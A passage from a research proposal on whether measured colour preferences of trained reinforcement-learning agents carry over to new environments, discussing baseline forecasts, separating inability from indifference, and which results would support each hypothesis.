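The average-agent forecast assigns every agent its group's average preference in the probe. If each agent's own reading predicts its behavior elsewhere no better than that average does, we have learned from the probe what this kind of training usually produces but nothing about a particular agent.

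The training-reward forecast predicts that the agent will make the best choice in each target environment, calculated from the true values of red and blue. It uses no data from the agents themselves. This forecast may be hard to improve on for a well-trained agent in a familiar layout. The probe is more useful where the agent has learned the wrong goal, or where the rewards for red and blue are equal.

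The third alternative is how often the agent makes each choice in the same probe. A greedy agent's choices in one fixed scene show only which value is higher, so we should also count its choices over many positions and convert the counts into a score, as Brown and Young did with the Elo system. If that score predicts behavior elsewhere as well as the action values do, experimenters would not need access to the agent's internals.

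OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show why such comparisons matter, since the previous model's rates correlated with the real ones almost as strongly.

### Telling inability from indifference

An agent that reaches the red and blue objects equally often may be unable to navigate rather than indifferent between them. To check, we first test whether it can find each object when the other is absent. We then put both objects back and move one closer. An indifferent agent should now favour the closer object, while the choices of an agent that can't navigate should hardly change.

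We should report "neither" as a separate outcome and keep the agents that often produce it in the results. In Hung's study, most of the unusable answers came from three of the eight models, so excluding those models changed which kinds of model the result described. Removing incompetent agents from our study could similarly make the probe look more reliable than it would be for a newly trained agent.

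Missing information can also look like a preference. Reveron-Fonseca's agents with memory succeeded on 95.0 per cent of episodes on new maps, compared with 61.9 per cent for small agents without memory. When he told the small agents how many steps had passed, their success rose to 90.7 per cent, so most of the apparent advantage of memory came from knowing the time. In our probe, an agent that can't tell how much time is left might learn to take whichever object is closer. Telling every agent how many steps have passed would rule out that explanation.

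Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to separate preference from ability using action values. Their example is a car that has to merge into a lane with another vehicle in it. An agent that favours speed may merge in front, and a more cautious one behind. When two agents choose different actions, the researchers attribute this to preference if three conditions hold:

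- both agents' action values strongly favour the action they chose;
- both agents give the current state about the same value;
- after each has followed its own policy for a set number of steps, both give the state they have reached about the same value.

If one agent values its outcome much less than the other does, the researchers put the disagreement down to ability.

We could apply these conditions to pairs of agents that choose different colours. We would need to check the agents' value estimates against the rewards they actually collect, because an agent that wrongly expects a reward could also pass. We would also need to account for the scale of the rewards, which affects the measure of confidence. Gajcin and colleagues convert action values into probabilities by softmax and suggest a threshold of at least 0.8. With values of 0.81 and 0.648, the favoured action gets a probability of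 0.54 and fails. If we multiplied all rewards by ten, the probability would rise to 0.83 and the same preference would pass.

### Results that would favour each answer

If training gives agents a preference that they keep in every environment, the agent term should be much larger than the interaction in all four settings, after correcting for distance and other known drawbacks. The probe should also beat the average-agent forecast in each setting, and agents with large gaps should go further out of their way for their favourite colour than agents with small gaps. Agreement in new layouts alone would be weaker evidence, because those layouts resemble the training ones.

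If a preference instead belongs to the agent and the situation together, the interaction between them should dominate even after small changes, such as a new wall that leaves both distances the same. The probe should predict choices in other scenes no better than the average-agent forecast, and we should not be able to tell in advance from any description of the scenes when it will succeed. The agents would also have to pass the tests with a single object, because otherwise the failed predictions might only show that the agents couldn't find their way.

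If measured preferences carry over only under certain conditions, forecasts should work in scenes that meet those conditions and fail in the rest. For example, they might work only when the agent has encountered both objects in training and the new scene is close to a familiar one, perhaps as measured by the bisimulation distance that Gunter and colleagues use. We would have to identify the conditions using half of the scenes and test them on the other half, because a long enough list of conditions can explain any pattern of successes and failures after the fact.

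Some results would leave the question undecided. If the agents within each group were nearly identical, we could not tell whether the probe measures individual preferences. Hung found no variation between models on four of his 15 outcomes. If the probe detected no preference in any agent, it might be insensitive. Cherep and colleagues point out that failing to detect a capacity does not show that it is absent.

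The estimates could also be too uncertain for us to choose between the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for the safety scores of five language models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. With an interval that wide, a model's score could be a good guide to how it compares with other models under new test conditions, or no guide at all. If our study produced a similarly wide interval, we would need more agents or more scenes, and we could use the variance split to tell which.
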